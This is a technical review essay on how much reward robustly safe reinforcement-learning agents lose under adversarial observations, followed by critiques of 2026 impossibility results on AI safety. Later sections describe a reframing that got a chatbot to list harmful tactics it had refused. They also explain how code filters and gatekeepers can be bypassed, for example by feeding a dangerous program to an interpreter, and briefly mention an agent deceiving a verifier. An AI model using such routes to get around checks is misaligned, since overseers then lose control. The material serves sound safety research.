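| 0.0001 | about 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | about 28 | 9.1 |
| 0.0025 | about 99 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 982 to 992 | 50 |

The last column comes from comparing an attacked agent with an unattacked one. We can pair their random choices so that they behave identically until the attack first changes an action, which happens with probability at most Lε per step. After that, the attacked agent's extra cost is at most 1 per step. The extra cost is therefore at most

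Lε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γLε)]

A robot on a ledge can reach this limit if one wrong step makes it fall and it incurs a cost of 1 at every time step from then on.

When Lε is 0.01, the bound is almost ten times the highest possible cost, so it excludes no possible cost. The bound reduces to κ when L or ε is zero, which is why Liu and colleagues call it tight, but it is far from tight at larger values. A better proof could lower the bound only so far, because a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step can add a cost of 50.

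Lowering p from 1 to 0 reduces the bound only from 992 to 982, although Liu and colleagues read this term as a reason for agents to keep their distance from unsafe states. The wall robot never hits the wall, and its safety comes entirely from its distance. But the bound gives no guarantee for it, because the robot switches from driving to stopping at a single reading, which makes L infinite. For Lε to be 0.0001 with a sensor error of 5 centimetres, the robot would have to change gradually from always driving to always stopping over at least 500 metres.

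A policy that ignores its observations is perfectly smooth, like the coin flip in the three-state example, but it isn't necessarily safe or productive. For example, a robot that always drives forward hits the wall, and one that never moves does no useful work.

### Different worst cases for reward and cost

The wall robot is in the most danger when its sensor reads too high, and it loses the most reward when the sensor reads too low. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that such a difference between the worst case for safety and the worst case for reward undermines the standard way of training agents under a constraint. Their adversary changes how the world evolves, as another driver might, but the same problem arises with false observations.

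Standard Lagrangian training trains the agent to maximise a single score, R − λC, where R is reward and C is cost. It raises λ when the cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. If the agent must withstand attacks, its score should be its reward under the adversary that is worst for reward, minus λ times its cost under the adversary that is worst for cost. If these adversaries differ, no single run of the task can provide both figures.

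Training against one adversary that minimises the combined score can fail. Suppose the wall robot stops when its sensor reads 0, and hitting the wall has a cost of 1. If the sensor reads 5 too low, the robot stops 5 centimetres away and scores 90. If it reads 5 too high, the robot hits the wall and scores 100 − λ. When λ is below 10, the adversary gets the lower score by making the sensor read too low. The robot then never hits the wall in training, so λ never rises, and the robot never learns to leave a margin.

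Ganguly and colleagues instead fix λ at a high value and penalise the agent only for exceeding the limit. With λ at 1,000, a collision gives a score of −900, so the adversary causes one whenever it can. The robot has to stop at a reading of 5 or more to prevent this. Once no collision is possible, the adversary can only reduce the reward. The method performed well in simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, and it kept cost within the limit.

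Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict by training against a single adversary chosen in advance, such as the one that maximises cost. If the agent's cost under that adversary is at most κ, it is safe under every other adversary within the budget. But training measures reward under the same attack, which can hide how much reward the agent gives up for robustness. If the wall robot stops at a reading of 5, it earns 90 when the sensor is accurate. When the sensor always reads 5 too high, the robot stops right at the wall and earns 100. Xu and colleagues estimate the worst-case cost separately from their defence of the reward.

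Strong duality, which the multiplier λ depends on, can also fail when the worst case for reward differs from the worst case for the constraint. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warned of this possibility for agents that don't know exactly how their actions affect the world. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then gave an example with two states, A and B. The agent earns 1 for each step in A and nothing in B, but it must spend a minimum amount of time in B, with later steps counting for less. An attempt to move from A to B succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent always returns to A after one step in B. The worst case for reward is a success probability of 0.75, because the agent then spends more time in B, whereas the worst case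 for the time requirement is 0.25.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a requirement of 1, but at their discount factor of 0.5 no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. A requirement of 0.11 is feasible and still shows the effect. To guarantee this, the agent has to attempt the move on 47% of its steps in A, which gives a worst-case reward of 1.70. The Lagrangian method gives a value of 1.73, which no policy of this kind can reach.

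An agent that can flip a coin before each episode does reach 1.73, by always attempting the move after heads and never after tails. Mixing policies this way works in general, because the worst case for a mixture is never worse than the average of the policies' separate worst cases. With mixing allowed, the best robust reward is still a concave function of the threshold, so strong duality holds whenever some policy stays strictly within the robust limit. The same reasoning applies to false observations. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof of strong duality for a different class of policies.

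Even when strong duality holds, gradient-based training can get stuck at a poor policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible worlds, one of which is the worst case for the objective and the other for the constraint. At one poor policy, the change that would improve the objective in the first world worsens the constraint in the second. The two effects cancel, so training stops there. The paper also proposed a method meant to avoid this problem, but an erratum withdraws the method's guarantee.

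*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that strong duality can fail, even without an adversary, when the limit applies to the highest cost at any moment instead of the expected total. For such limits, λ may not correctly measure the reward lost by adding a safety margin.

None of these papers proves a lower bound on the reward an agent must give up to be robustly safe, and no such bound seems to have been published elsewhere. Liu and colleagues bound the harm an attack can do, not the reward lost by guarding against it. Ganguly and colleagues bound how much reward their method loses while learning, but they compare it with the best robustly safe policy, so their bound leaves out the reward lost to robustness itself. A lower bound for all tasks would have to be zero, since robustness doesn't reduce reward when the charging point is far enough from the wall. A useful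 bound would need an assumption about how quickly reward rises near the limit, such as the 2 points per centimetre in the first wall example.

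## How much reward do robustly safe agents lose in experiments?

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, agents trained to stay safe under corrupted observations earned 10% to 56% less reward than ordinary safe agents when no observations were corrupted. A car, a drone and a four-legged walker (the "ant") each learned a run task and a circle task. The run task rewards speed. The circle task rewards moving around a large circle, but the robot must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The limit is 5 rule violations per episode.

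Ordinary training here is the Lagrangian method described earlier. The robust version adds an adversary that maximises either cost or reward, with a budget that grows gradually so the agent does not become too cautious early on. The table gives the reward without an attack, then the highest average cost under any of five attacks. The averages cover five training runs, with 50 test episodes each.

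| Task | Ordinary training | Trained against maximum-cost attack | Trained against maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, cost 184 | 506 (−10%), cost 0.0 | 498 (−11%), cost 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346, cost 79 | 263 (−24%), cost 13.5 | 226 (−35%), cost 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703, cost 121 | 615 (−12%), cost 5.3 | 596 (−15%), cost 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447, cost 89 | 270 (−40%), cost 9.0 | 275 (−39%), cost 2.2 |
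| Drone-Circle | 707, cost 42 | 310 (−56%), cost 11.2 | 358 (−49%), cost 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, cost 81 | 122 (−35%), cost 9.0 | 123 (−34%), cost 5.7 |

In Car-Run, the worst attack on the ordinary car caused 184 violations in a 200-step episode and raised its reward from 561 to 625. Robust training prevented nearly all of these violations. In the other tasks, it greatly reduced the cost but often left the cost above the limit of 5. Agents trained against the maximum-cost attack met the limit only in Car-Run, while those trained against the maximum-reward attack met it in three tasks. Some of the agents in the table would therefore need to be even more cautious to satisfy the constraint.

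### Why the circle tasks lose more

In the run tasks, reward is roughly proportional to speed, so driving 10% slower costs about 10% of the reward. In the circle tasks, the main part of the reward at each step is

(distance from centre × speed around the centre) / (1 + distance from the target circle)

A robot that keeps away from the edge of the strip earns less reward, because the numerator is smaller and the denominator is larger. Suppose the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 8 units to each side of the centre. At the edge, halfway up the strip, a robot moving at speed 1 earns 8/3 = 2.67 per step. One unit further in, it earns 7/4 = 1.75, or 34% less.

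Over a whole lap the loss is smaller, because the robot can still follow the circle at the top and bottom of the strip. A robot that follows the circle where it can and the edge elsewhere loses about 14% if it stays one unit further in from the edge. To lose 40%, as the car did, it would have to stay more than 3 units from each edge. So the geometry can explain the large losses only if the robots needed very wide margins.

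Results with a second training algorithm, FOCOPS, suggest that the margins were wider than necessary. In Car-Circle, the robust FOCOPS agent earned a reward of 306, with a cost of at most 1.6 under three attacks. That reward is about 30 points more than the first algorithm's robust agents earned, so at least that much of their loss was probably avoidable. The ordinary FOCOPS agent earned about the same as the robust one, at 304, but only because it was weak. The first algorithm's ordinary agent earned 447, and the robust FOCOPS agent's reward was 32% lower than that.

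### Agents that kept their reward

Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty on changes in behaviour that Zhang and colleagues had developed for agents without a safety limit. Agents with this penalty lost 5% or less of their reward in every task except Drone-Circle, where they lost 15%. But the penalty did not make them safe. Their highest cost under attack ranged from 14 in Car-Run to 126 in Car-Circle, where the ordinary agent's was 89. The penalty was based on an attack that changes the agent's actions as much as possible, whether or not the new actions are dangerous.

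When Liu and colleagues based the penalty on the maximum-cost attack instead, the car in Car-Run earned 552 with a cost of at most 3.3. It met the cost limit under all five attacks and lost only 1.6% of the reward, so most of the 10% loss from adversarial training was unnecessary, at least against these attacks. The maximum-reward attack raised the penalised car's reward by 3%, compared with 9% for the adversarially trained car, and an agent whose behaviour changes less under attack can drive closer to the speed limit.

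The same method earned almost no reward on some harder tasks. In Ant-Circle, its agent's reward was below 1. In Drone-Run, a version based on the maximum-reward attack had no constraint violations, but its reward was only 0.3, compared with 263 for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues explain that this attack selects observations that lead the agent to high-reward actions, and the penalty then makes the agent respond to them as it would in its true, less rewarding situation. The agent therefore learns to avoid the actions it needs for the task.

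### Errors that build up over time

In the attacks above, the attacker can choose a new error at every step, but a faulty positioning signal may drift steadily in one direction. Xu and colleagues model this drift by limiting how much the error can change between steps, with a limit that grows as the errors accumulate. Their method, TCRL, trains a network to estimate the highest cost an attack could lead to. It bounds the range of actions that false observations could trigger and assumes that the agent takes the one with the highest cost. The printed training formula uses the action with the lowest cost, which contradicts the definition and may be a misprint. Two further constraints are meant to make the agent's rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

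The experiments covered four tasks, with ten training runs each, and compared TCRL with Liu and colleagues' training against the maximum-cost attack. The last two columns give the cost under the maximum-cost attack, then under the drifting attack.

| Task | Ordinary reward | Maximum-cost training, reward | TCRL, reward | Maximum-cost training, cost | TCRL, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 | 559 (−31%) | 669 (−17%) | 8.6, 25.3 | 15.6, 3.8 |
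| Ball-Run | 1,132 | 1,008 (−11%) | 1,032 (−9%) | 4.6, 29.3 | 6.6, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 175 | 154 (−12%) | 161 (−8%) | 2.7, 2.8 | 7.6, 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 814 | 762 (−6%) | 760 (−7%) | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2 |

TCRL lost less reward than the older method in three of the four tasks and kept the cost below 5 under the drifting attack in all four. But under the maximum-cost attack, its cost was higher than the older method's in every task and above the limit in three, so some of the reward it preserved may reflect weaker protection. The largest improvement, in Ball-Circle, is uncertain because the standard deviations of both methods' rewards exceeded 200.

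The ordinary agents are an imperfect baseline. In Ball-Circle, the ordinary agent broke the limit even without an attack, with a cost of 7.8. An agent trained with random noise met the limit without an attack and earned 764. Measured against that agent, TCRL's loss is 12% rather than 17%. In Car-Run, TCRL earned 900 under the drifting attack with a cost of only 0.2. An agent acting on altered observations behaves like some other policy acting on accurate ones, so this result implies that a safe policy can earn 900. If the figure is correct, the ordinary agent's 814 is far below the best safe reward, and the true loss is larger than the table shows.

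### Robots that use cameras and laser scanners

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested a physical robot that follows a person at about one metre. One of its networks uses a laser scan of 541 distances to choose among seven movements. They trained this network never to drive forward when an object was close in front, using a method that proves the network obeys this rule for every scan the rule covers. At the first safety level, the rule applied if three adjacent front readings were below 20 centimetres and all others were at most 3 metres. At the second, one close front reading was enough. The third also covered scans in which the other readings were as high as 4 metres.

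The ordinary network completed all seven test courses, although an attack could make it drive toward a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The networks trained at the three safety levels completed five, four and none.

Safety probably doesn't require the drop from four courses to none. A robot that never drives forward with an object within 20 centimetres of its front satisfies the second and third levels. The third level should therefore make the task harder only if a course requires the robot to drive forward that close to an object. The network trained at the third level was right on only 57% of its own training examples, compared with 97% at the second level, which also suggests that training failed.

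A second network recognised hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Across seven test scenarios, it made two mistakes after ordinary training, two after adversarial training with a budget of 1 colour step out of 255, and 18 with a budget of 2. The network trained with the larger budget correctly classified only 32.5% of attacked training images, no better than guessing among its three classes. Lechner and colleagues had adjusted only its last few layers. Its 18 mistakes therefore show that this training method failed, but not how much accuracy a robust network must lose.

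Newer methods narrowed the loss. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 networks, including larger ones and vision transformers. One experiment tested steering networks in a driving simulator, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, while none of the networks adversarially trained with large perturbation budgets drove safely. The ordinary networks drove best overall, and adversarial training was especially harmful in autumn, a season missing from the training data.

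The gesture results were better. The largest transformer reached 88.9% accuracy on new images and 89.7% on attacked validation images when the researchers also perturbed its parameters during training. After ordinary training, the same transformer scored 85.9% and 20.8%, so robustness did not reduce its accuracy on new images. The best ordinary network of any design reached 94.1% on new images, about 5 points higher. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude", but this transformer is an exception. For the laser scanner, larger networks helped less. The best network at the first safety level reached 78.7% validation accuracy, and the best ordinary one reached 85.7%.

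### Necessary margins, poor training and oversized budgets

Some of the loss may come from a necessary safety margin, like the wall robot's. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), this margin disappears if the system starts in a known state and moves without random disturbances, even when its sensor is noisy.

Training can add to the loss of reward, as the failed ant and drone agents show. The results also depend on settings such as the weight given to robustness, which researchers usually choose by trial and error and then keep fixed. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) instead adjusts this weight during training, although its agents have no separate safety limit.

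An agent also loses reward unnecessarily if it prepares for larger errors than its sensors make. Liu and colleagues gave the cars a larger error budget than the other robots because the car tasks were easier to train, so these budgets are not estimates of real sensor error. Random errors within the same budgets did much less damage than deliberate attacks. Both ants stayed within the cost limit under random noise without robust training. In Car-Run, Drone-Run and Car-Circle, training with random noise was enough to protect the robots and reduced their reward by only 1% to 4%. But real errors can be worse than this noise because a faulty sensor may be wrong in the same direction for many steps.

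In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that training for the worst case makes agents too conservative. Their method estimates outcomes under several levels of random noise and learns how much weight to give each level. They prove that this is equivalent to the worst-case problem if the weights cover the worst disturbances. Both problems then have the same best policy, so any extra reward must come from better training. If the weights don't cover the worst disturbances, the agent may earn more reward, but with a weaker guarantee.

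A more accurate sensor model can reduce the loss without ignoring real errors. In simulations, *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) found that a noise model that varies with the system's state gave less cautious control and better tracking than a fixed one. Another option is to correct unsafe actions while the agent is running. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies this for drones with unreliable satellite positioning, either alongside robust training or in place of it.

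### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could measure each cause separately in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Suppose the wall robot moves on a grid and must never hit the wall. At each step, a computer can list every position consistent with the robot's readings and movements so far. Working backwards from the last step, it can find, for each possible list, which actions are safe from every position on it. Among policies that use only these actions, it can then choose the one that earns the most reward when the sensor is accurate. This policy is the robust optimum for a robot with memory, and finding it requires no training.

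The next step would be to train agents with the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, giving them the same memory. The problem is also small enough to compute the worst attack on each agent, which would settle whether the agent was safe.

For example, in the first version of the wall problem, the best reward is 100 with an accurate sensor and 90 with a budget of 5 centimetres. Suppose a trained agent never hits the wall under attack but earns 76 when the sensor is accurate. Suppose also that the real sensor is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres, for which the robust optimum is 96. Of the 24 points lost, 4 are necessary, 6 come from the oversized budget and 14 come from training.

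Longer training and more runs would show whether the 14 points can be recovered. Researchers could also start training from the robust optimum. If the agent then moved to a policy with less reward, the training method would be causing the loss.

For larger robots, the best robustly safe agent usually cannot be found exactly, but the reward lost by any robustly safe agent is an upper limit on the necessary loss. In Car-Run, the penalised car earns 1.6% less reward than the ordinary agent, which suggests that the necessary loss there is at most 1.6%, provided that no stronger attack can push the car's cost above 5.

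## Has a general limit on safe and capable agents been proved?

Only a proof can show that some loss of capability is unavoidable. Five papers from 2026 propose general limits on how robust, helpful or safe an AI system can be. None of them proves that an agent must give up reward to stay within a safety limit when its observations are corrupted. Most of their theorems are sound, but they cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

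### Two ceilings added together

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. One such model, OpenVLA, completes about 95% of the tasks in some simulated tests, but fewer than 5% when an attacker can change each colour value in the image by up to 16 out of 255. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) looks for a theoretical limit that would explain this drop.

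The result uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A) measures how unpredictable A is. A choice among k equally likely options has an entropy of ln k, in units called nats. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. Let X be the image, δ the attacker's change and X̃ the attacked image. Let A* be the action an expert would take, A the model's action on X, and Ã its action on X̃. Tai defines

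capability = I(A*; A)

robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

and proves that

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the expert's action plus the information about the image that survives the attack.

Capability is at most H(A*), the entropy of the expert's action, because the model's action cannot contain more information about the expert's action than that. The model computes A from X and Ã from X̃, and processing cannot create information, so I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃). The term subtracted from I(A; Ã) in the definition of robustness is never negative, so robustness is also at most I(X; X̃). Adding the two limits proves the inequality.

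The inequality therefore only combines two separate upper limits, one on capability and one on robustness. Tai also proves that a system can reach both at once. Suppose a robot must put each part into one of four bins arranged in a circle, and the image shows the correct bin. Each bin is equally likely to be correct. The attacker randomly either leaves the image alone or makes it show the next bin in the circle. The table gives the results for three policies, in nats.

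| Policy | Capability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bin shown | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Use bin 1 if the image shows 1 or 2, and bin 3 if it shows 3 or 4 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Always use bin 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The most capable policy is also the most robust by this measure. Moving from the second policy to the first improves both capability and robustness, so Tai's conclusion that "robustness is never free" within the limit does not follow.

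Both ceilings can be reached only if the attacker's change is independent of the model's action. It normally isn't when the attacker designs the change for each image, so both ceilings may then be out of reach. Even so, the inequality doesn't show how raising one quantity would affect the other. A trade-off theorem needs a limit on one quantity that falls as the other rises, like the bound of Tsipras and colleagues for classifiers.

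Tai's measure of robustness also differs from the usual meaning. Suppose the attacker always makes the image show the next bin, and the robot uses the bin shown. The robot uses the wrong bin every time, but its original action can be worked out exactly from its action under attack, so measured robustness reaches its maximum of 1.39 nats. A robot that always uses bin 1 is immune to every attack, yet its measured robustness is zero. The results for OpenVLA show a similar mismatch. On one set of tasks, measured robustness rose from 1.26 to 1.46 nats as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 16/255, while the number of successful runs fell from five out of six to none. Adversarial training lowered measured robustness from 1.37 to 0.16 nats at a budget of 8/255.

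For OpenVLA, the limit is also far above what the model achieves. Its capability and robustness together came to between 3.6 and 10.6 nats, whereas Tai estimates the limit at about 3,000 to 6,000. Most of that is image detail irrelevant to a movement described by seven numbers. Counting only the information that passes through the model's image encoder lowers the limit to between 86 and 142 nats at 8/255, which is still at least ten times the model's total. Both estimates treat the perturbation as random noise. A real attacker computes it from the image and the model, so more information may survive, and the limit can vary with the model, although Tai describes the main limit as independent of it. Tai found no violations of the inequality in 308 tests, but this isn't evidence of a trade-off, because every system satisfies a valid inequality.

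### Advice that reaches both sides

Some information is useful to both victims and aggressors. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead wrote that a coworker might be planning to do this to them and asked what to expect, it listed the tactics, so anyone who wants the list can get it by asking the second question.

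To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid the problem, they model it as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Both players know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, and an AI adviser has no such limit. The theorem is that three conditions cannot all hold:

- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy (maximal helpfulness).
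- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his best strategy (non-maximal harmfulness).
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it (no situational awareness).

If the advice is public and the attacker can compute anything the defender can, he can also work out the defender's best strategy. He can then use it to derive his own, which is much easier than starting from nothing.

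For example, suppose a defender can guard only one of two doors. She loses 3 if the attacker enters by an unguarded left door, 1 if he enters by an unguarded right door, and nothing if he tries the guarded door. Her best strategy is to guard the left door 75% of the time, which gives an average loss of 0.75 whichever door he tries. If he tries the left door with probability q, she loses 1 − q on average when she guards the left door and 3q when she guards the right door. Since her best strategy uses both options, his best strategy must make these losses equal, so q is 1/4.

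With many options, the attacker has to solve a system of linear equations. Without advice, he would have to solve a linear program, which complexity theorists believe is harder to divide among many processors. The theorem is interesting only for an attacker who can solve the equations but not the linear program, an artificial assumption because an ordinary computer solves both quickly. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a second class of games, in which the defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the guards can be split into two groups of equal total strength. That question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it quickly in every case, but the defender's best strategy reveals the answer.

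The theorem rules out a combination of extremes. It requires perfect help in every game, and it counts the advice as maximally harmful only if the attacker can find his best strategy in every game. Advice that is slightly less than perfect could still satisfy the other two conditions. The theorem also defines harm by what the attacker can work out rather than by what the defender loses. Suppose that, without advice, the defender guards each door half the time and the attacker always tries the left one. She loses 1.5 on average. If both then receive the advice and play their best strategies, her average loss falls to 0.75.

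Another game shows how much making advice public can reduce its value. A treasure is in one of two places, and each player searches one of them. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it and shares it half the time, so she averages 3/4. If the advice is public, both players go to the right place and her average falls back to 1/2.

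This doesn't happen in every game, because some facts are useful to only one side. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. Only the defender can gain from knowing the situation in two of them, and only the attacker can in the other two. Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the adviser publicly reveals every situation, the gains cancel and the average is still 1/2. If it reveals only the situations that help the defender, she wins whenever it speaks and averages 1/2 otherwise, so she averages 3/4 overall. The attacker can infer from silence that one of the other two situations holds, but not which.

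Silence can be more revealing when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know her strength prefers a minor attack. An adviser that wants to help her will announce that she is strong whenever this is true, because the attacker then leaves her alone. If the adviser says nothing, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack. With the payoffs that Mattsson and colleagues use, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 without an adviser to −3.5 with one. An adviser that could commit in advance to saying nothing would avoid this loss.

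The limit in the main theorem arises because the adviser cannot tell the two players apart. An agent that gets identical observations in two states that need different actions has the same problem, and more information helps in both cases. If the adviser can reach the defender privately, it can help her fully without helping the attacker. In practice, a company can check users before giving them access, or a chatbot can ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker. Attackers can imitate victims, so how much these measures help depends on what the system can verify and how much effort the imitation takes.

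### Risk limits for systems that change themselves

A system that improves itself might propose thousands of changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep its total risk finite while accepting an unlimited number of safe changes. At each step, let u be the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and s the probability if it is safe. Keeping total risk finite means that the sum of u over all steps is finite, and accepting an unlimited number of safe changes means that the sum of s is infinite.

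Suppose the gate sees only a few features of each change, and that safe changes are never more than 20 times as likely as unsafe ones to have any given features. Then s is at most 20u, whatever rule the gate uses. If the values of u add up to 1, the values of s add up to at most 20. Scrivens proves a more general version in which this ratio can be unlimited as long as very large ratios are rare enough. In that case

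s ≤ C · u^β

where C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. If u falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ at step n, for some p above 1, and the overlap is large enough for that p, the sum of s is finite.

The result depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the gate uses a single score that is normally distributed for both kinds of change, with means one standard deviation apart. If u falls like 1/(n · (ln n)²), the sum of u is finite but the sum of s grows without limit. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and also calculates limits for a fixed number of steps. When the values of u add up to 1, the values of s add up to at most 9 over 100 steps, 33 over 10,000 and 87 over a million. In this example, acceptance can grow without limit at finite risk, but only very slowly.

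These sums count accepted changes but don't measure how much each one improves the system. A single change might add a great deal of capability, so a limit on the number of changes is not a limit on capability.

Scrivens also describes a gate that accepts no unsafe changes. Suppose the system starts with a safety margin m, and its behaviour changes by at most L per unit of change in its parameters. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe, and the gate accepts only those. If half of all safe changes are this small, the values of s add up to 500,000 over a million steps, compared with 87 for the best gate in the previous example.

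Scrivens concludes that safety gates should verify changes instead of classifying them. But a verifying gate also accepts or rejects changes, so the theorem would apply to it if safe and unsafe changes overlapped in the full set of parameters. They don't overlap there because any particular set of parameters is either safe or unsafe. The overlap appears when a classifier reduces thousands of parameters to a few features, which makes some safe and unsafe versions look alike. The verifying gate avoids the limit because it has more information than the classifier.

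Its limitation is that every change it accepts leaves the system in the same small region around its starting point, so even 500,000 changes would not amount to unlimited improvement. Going further requires a proof that a new starting point is safe. Scrivens calculates that for a language model the size of Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, the region has room for about two training steps.

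The gate also rejects many safe changes. Scrivens tested it on GPT-2, an older language model, and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) stayed below twice its starting level. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The region's size depended on an estimate of L, so even the 50 changes inside it were not strictly proved safe.

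### Safe programs that no rulebook certifies

A system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The programs must never perform a forbidden operation called "opening the safe". The gatekeeper can read the code and has unlimited time, but needs evidence a machine can check in a finite number of steps.

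A record of a program's run can prove that the program has opened the safe, but while the run continues, no record of it so far can prove that the program never will. For example, a program might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require a proof of the conjecture. In general, a program can simulate any computation and open the safe if that computation stops. A rulebook that certified every safe program, and no unsafe one, could therefore be used to identify every computation that never stops, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

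Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would be wrong. A rulebook that makes no mistakes therefore cannot certify the program, which searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is longer than the code that checks the certificates by a roughly fixed amount, which was about 940 characters in a demonstration with four simple checkers.

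In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply similar arguments to a language model that can run programs. They call an agent unsafe if it ever runs a program that does the same thing as a known dangerous program. An agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether an agent is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

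Filters have the same difficulty. Any dangerous program has infinitely many equivalent versions, so a finite blacklist always misses some. No filter can block every version without also blocking harmless programs. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes a general interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give the interpreter the dangerous program as data.

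When safety is undecidable, no algorithm gives the right answer for every agent, but it can still be possible to prove a particular agent safe. For example, an agent that always makes the same harmless request is obviously safe. Franco and Gershenson prove that every certification method fails to certify some agent that behaves this way, but that agent's code is contrived. At each step, the agent checks whether the method has certified it yet, and it would make a dangerous request if so. A developer who wanted the same behaviour could write a simpler agent that is easy to certify.

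### When certification costs capability

Requiring certification further restricts the policies a constrained agent may use, so the highest reward from a certified policy cannot exceed the highest reward from a safe one. The two are equal if at least one of the best safe policies can be certified, even if none of the others can.

Enforcing the rule against opening the safe does not reduce what safe programs can do. A developer can replace every instruction that opens the safe with one that stops the program. The new program is obviously safe. If the original was also safe, it would never have reached the replaced instructions, so the two programs behave identically. Every safe program therefore has an equivalent that is easy to certify, even though some safe programs are hard to certify as written.

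Pérez-Acle's second rule is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Here too, certification need not reduce capability. The gatekeeper can run a second copy of the program with a dummy secret and publish only what that copy produces. If the original program obeyed the rule, its published output is unchanged, apart perhaps from the timing.

The third rule, that a program must eventually answer every request, does reduce what certified programs can do. A computer can list all the certified programs in order. It can therefore also run a program that responds to request n by running the nth certified program on that request and adding 1 to its answer. This new program always answers, because every certified program does, but its answer to request n differs from the nth certified program's. No certified program therefore gives the same answers to every request, though nobody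 is likely to need such an odd program.

Pérez-Acle makes a related distinction between the programs a gatekeeper must admit and those it may admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. If users need only certain simple kinds of program, such a list may exist even though no list covers every safe program. Similarly, the Linux kernel admits an extension only if an automatic checker can prove it safe. Certification reduces capability if no checkable list of safe programs covers what users need, or if the list in use is cruder than necessary.

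Simulations suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. Among 483,641 very short programs, methods that gave a verdict only with proof settled 98.2% of the cases for the first rule. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and every violation Pérez-Acle could identify occurred within 128 steps. These programs are much simpler than the code that AI agents write, and an agent trying to deceive the gatekeeper would not choose programs at random.

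A time limit makes every rule checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right must spend nearly that long on some programs. If it were much faster, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. So in the worst case, checking a program in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation.

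Real agents also have limited memory, which makes their safety decidable in principle. Suppose an agent's context holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, and every program it runs has a time limit. Franco and Gershenson show that a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may need to examine

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

contexts. With ten possible values and only 20 entries, that is more than 10²⁰. Reading the agent's code can help in particular cases, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves every problem of this kind.

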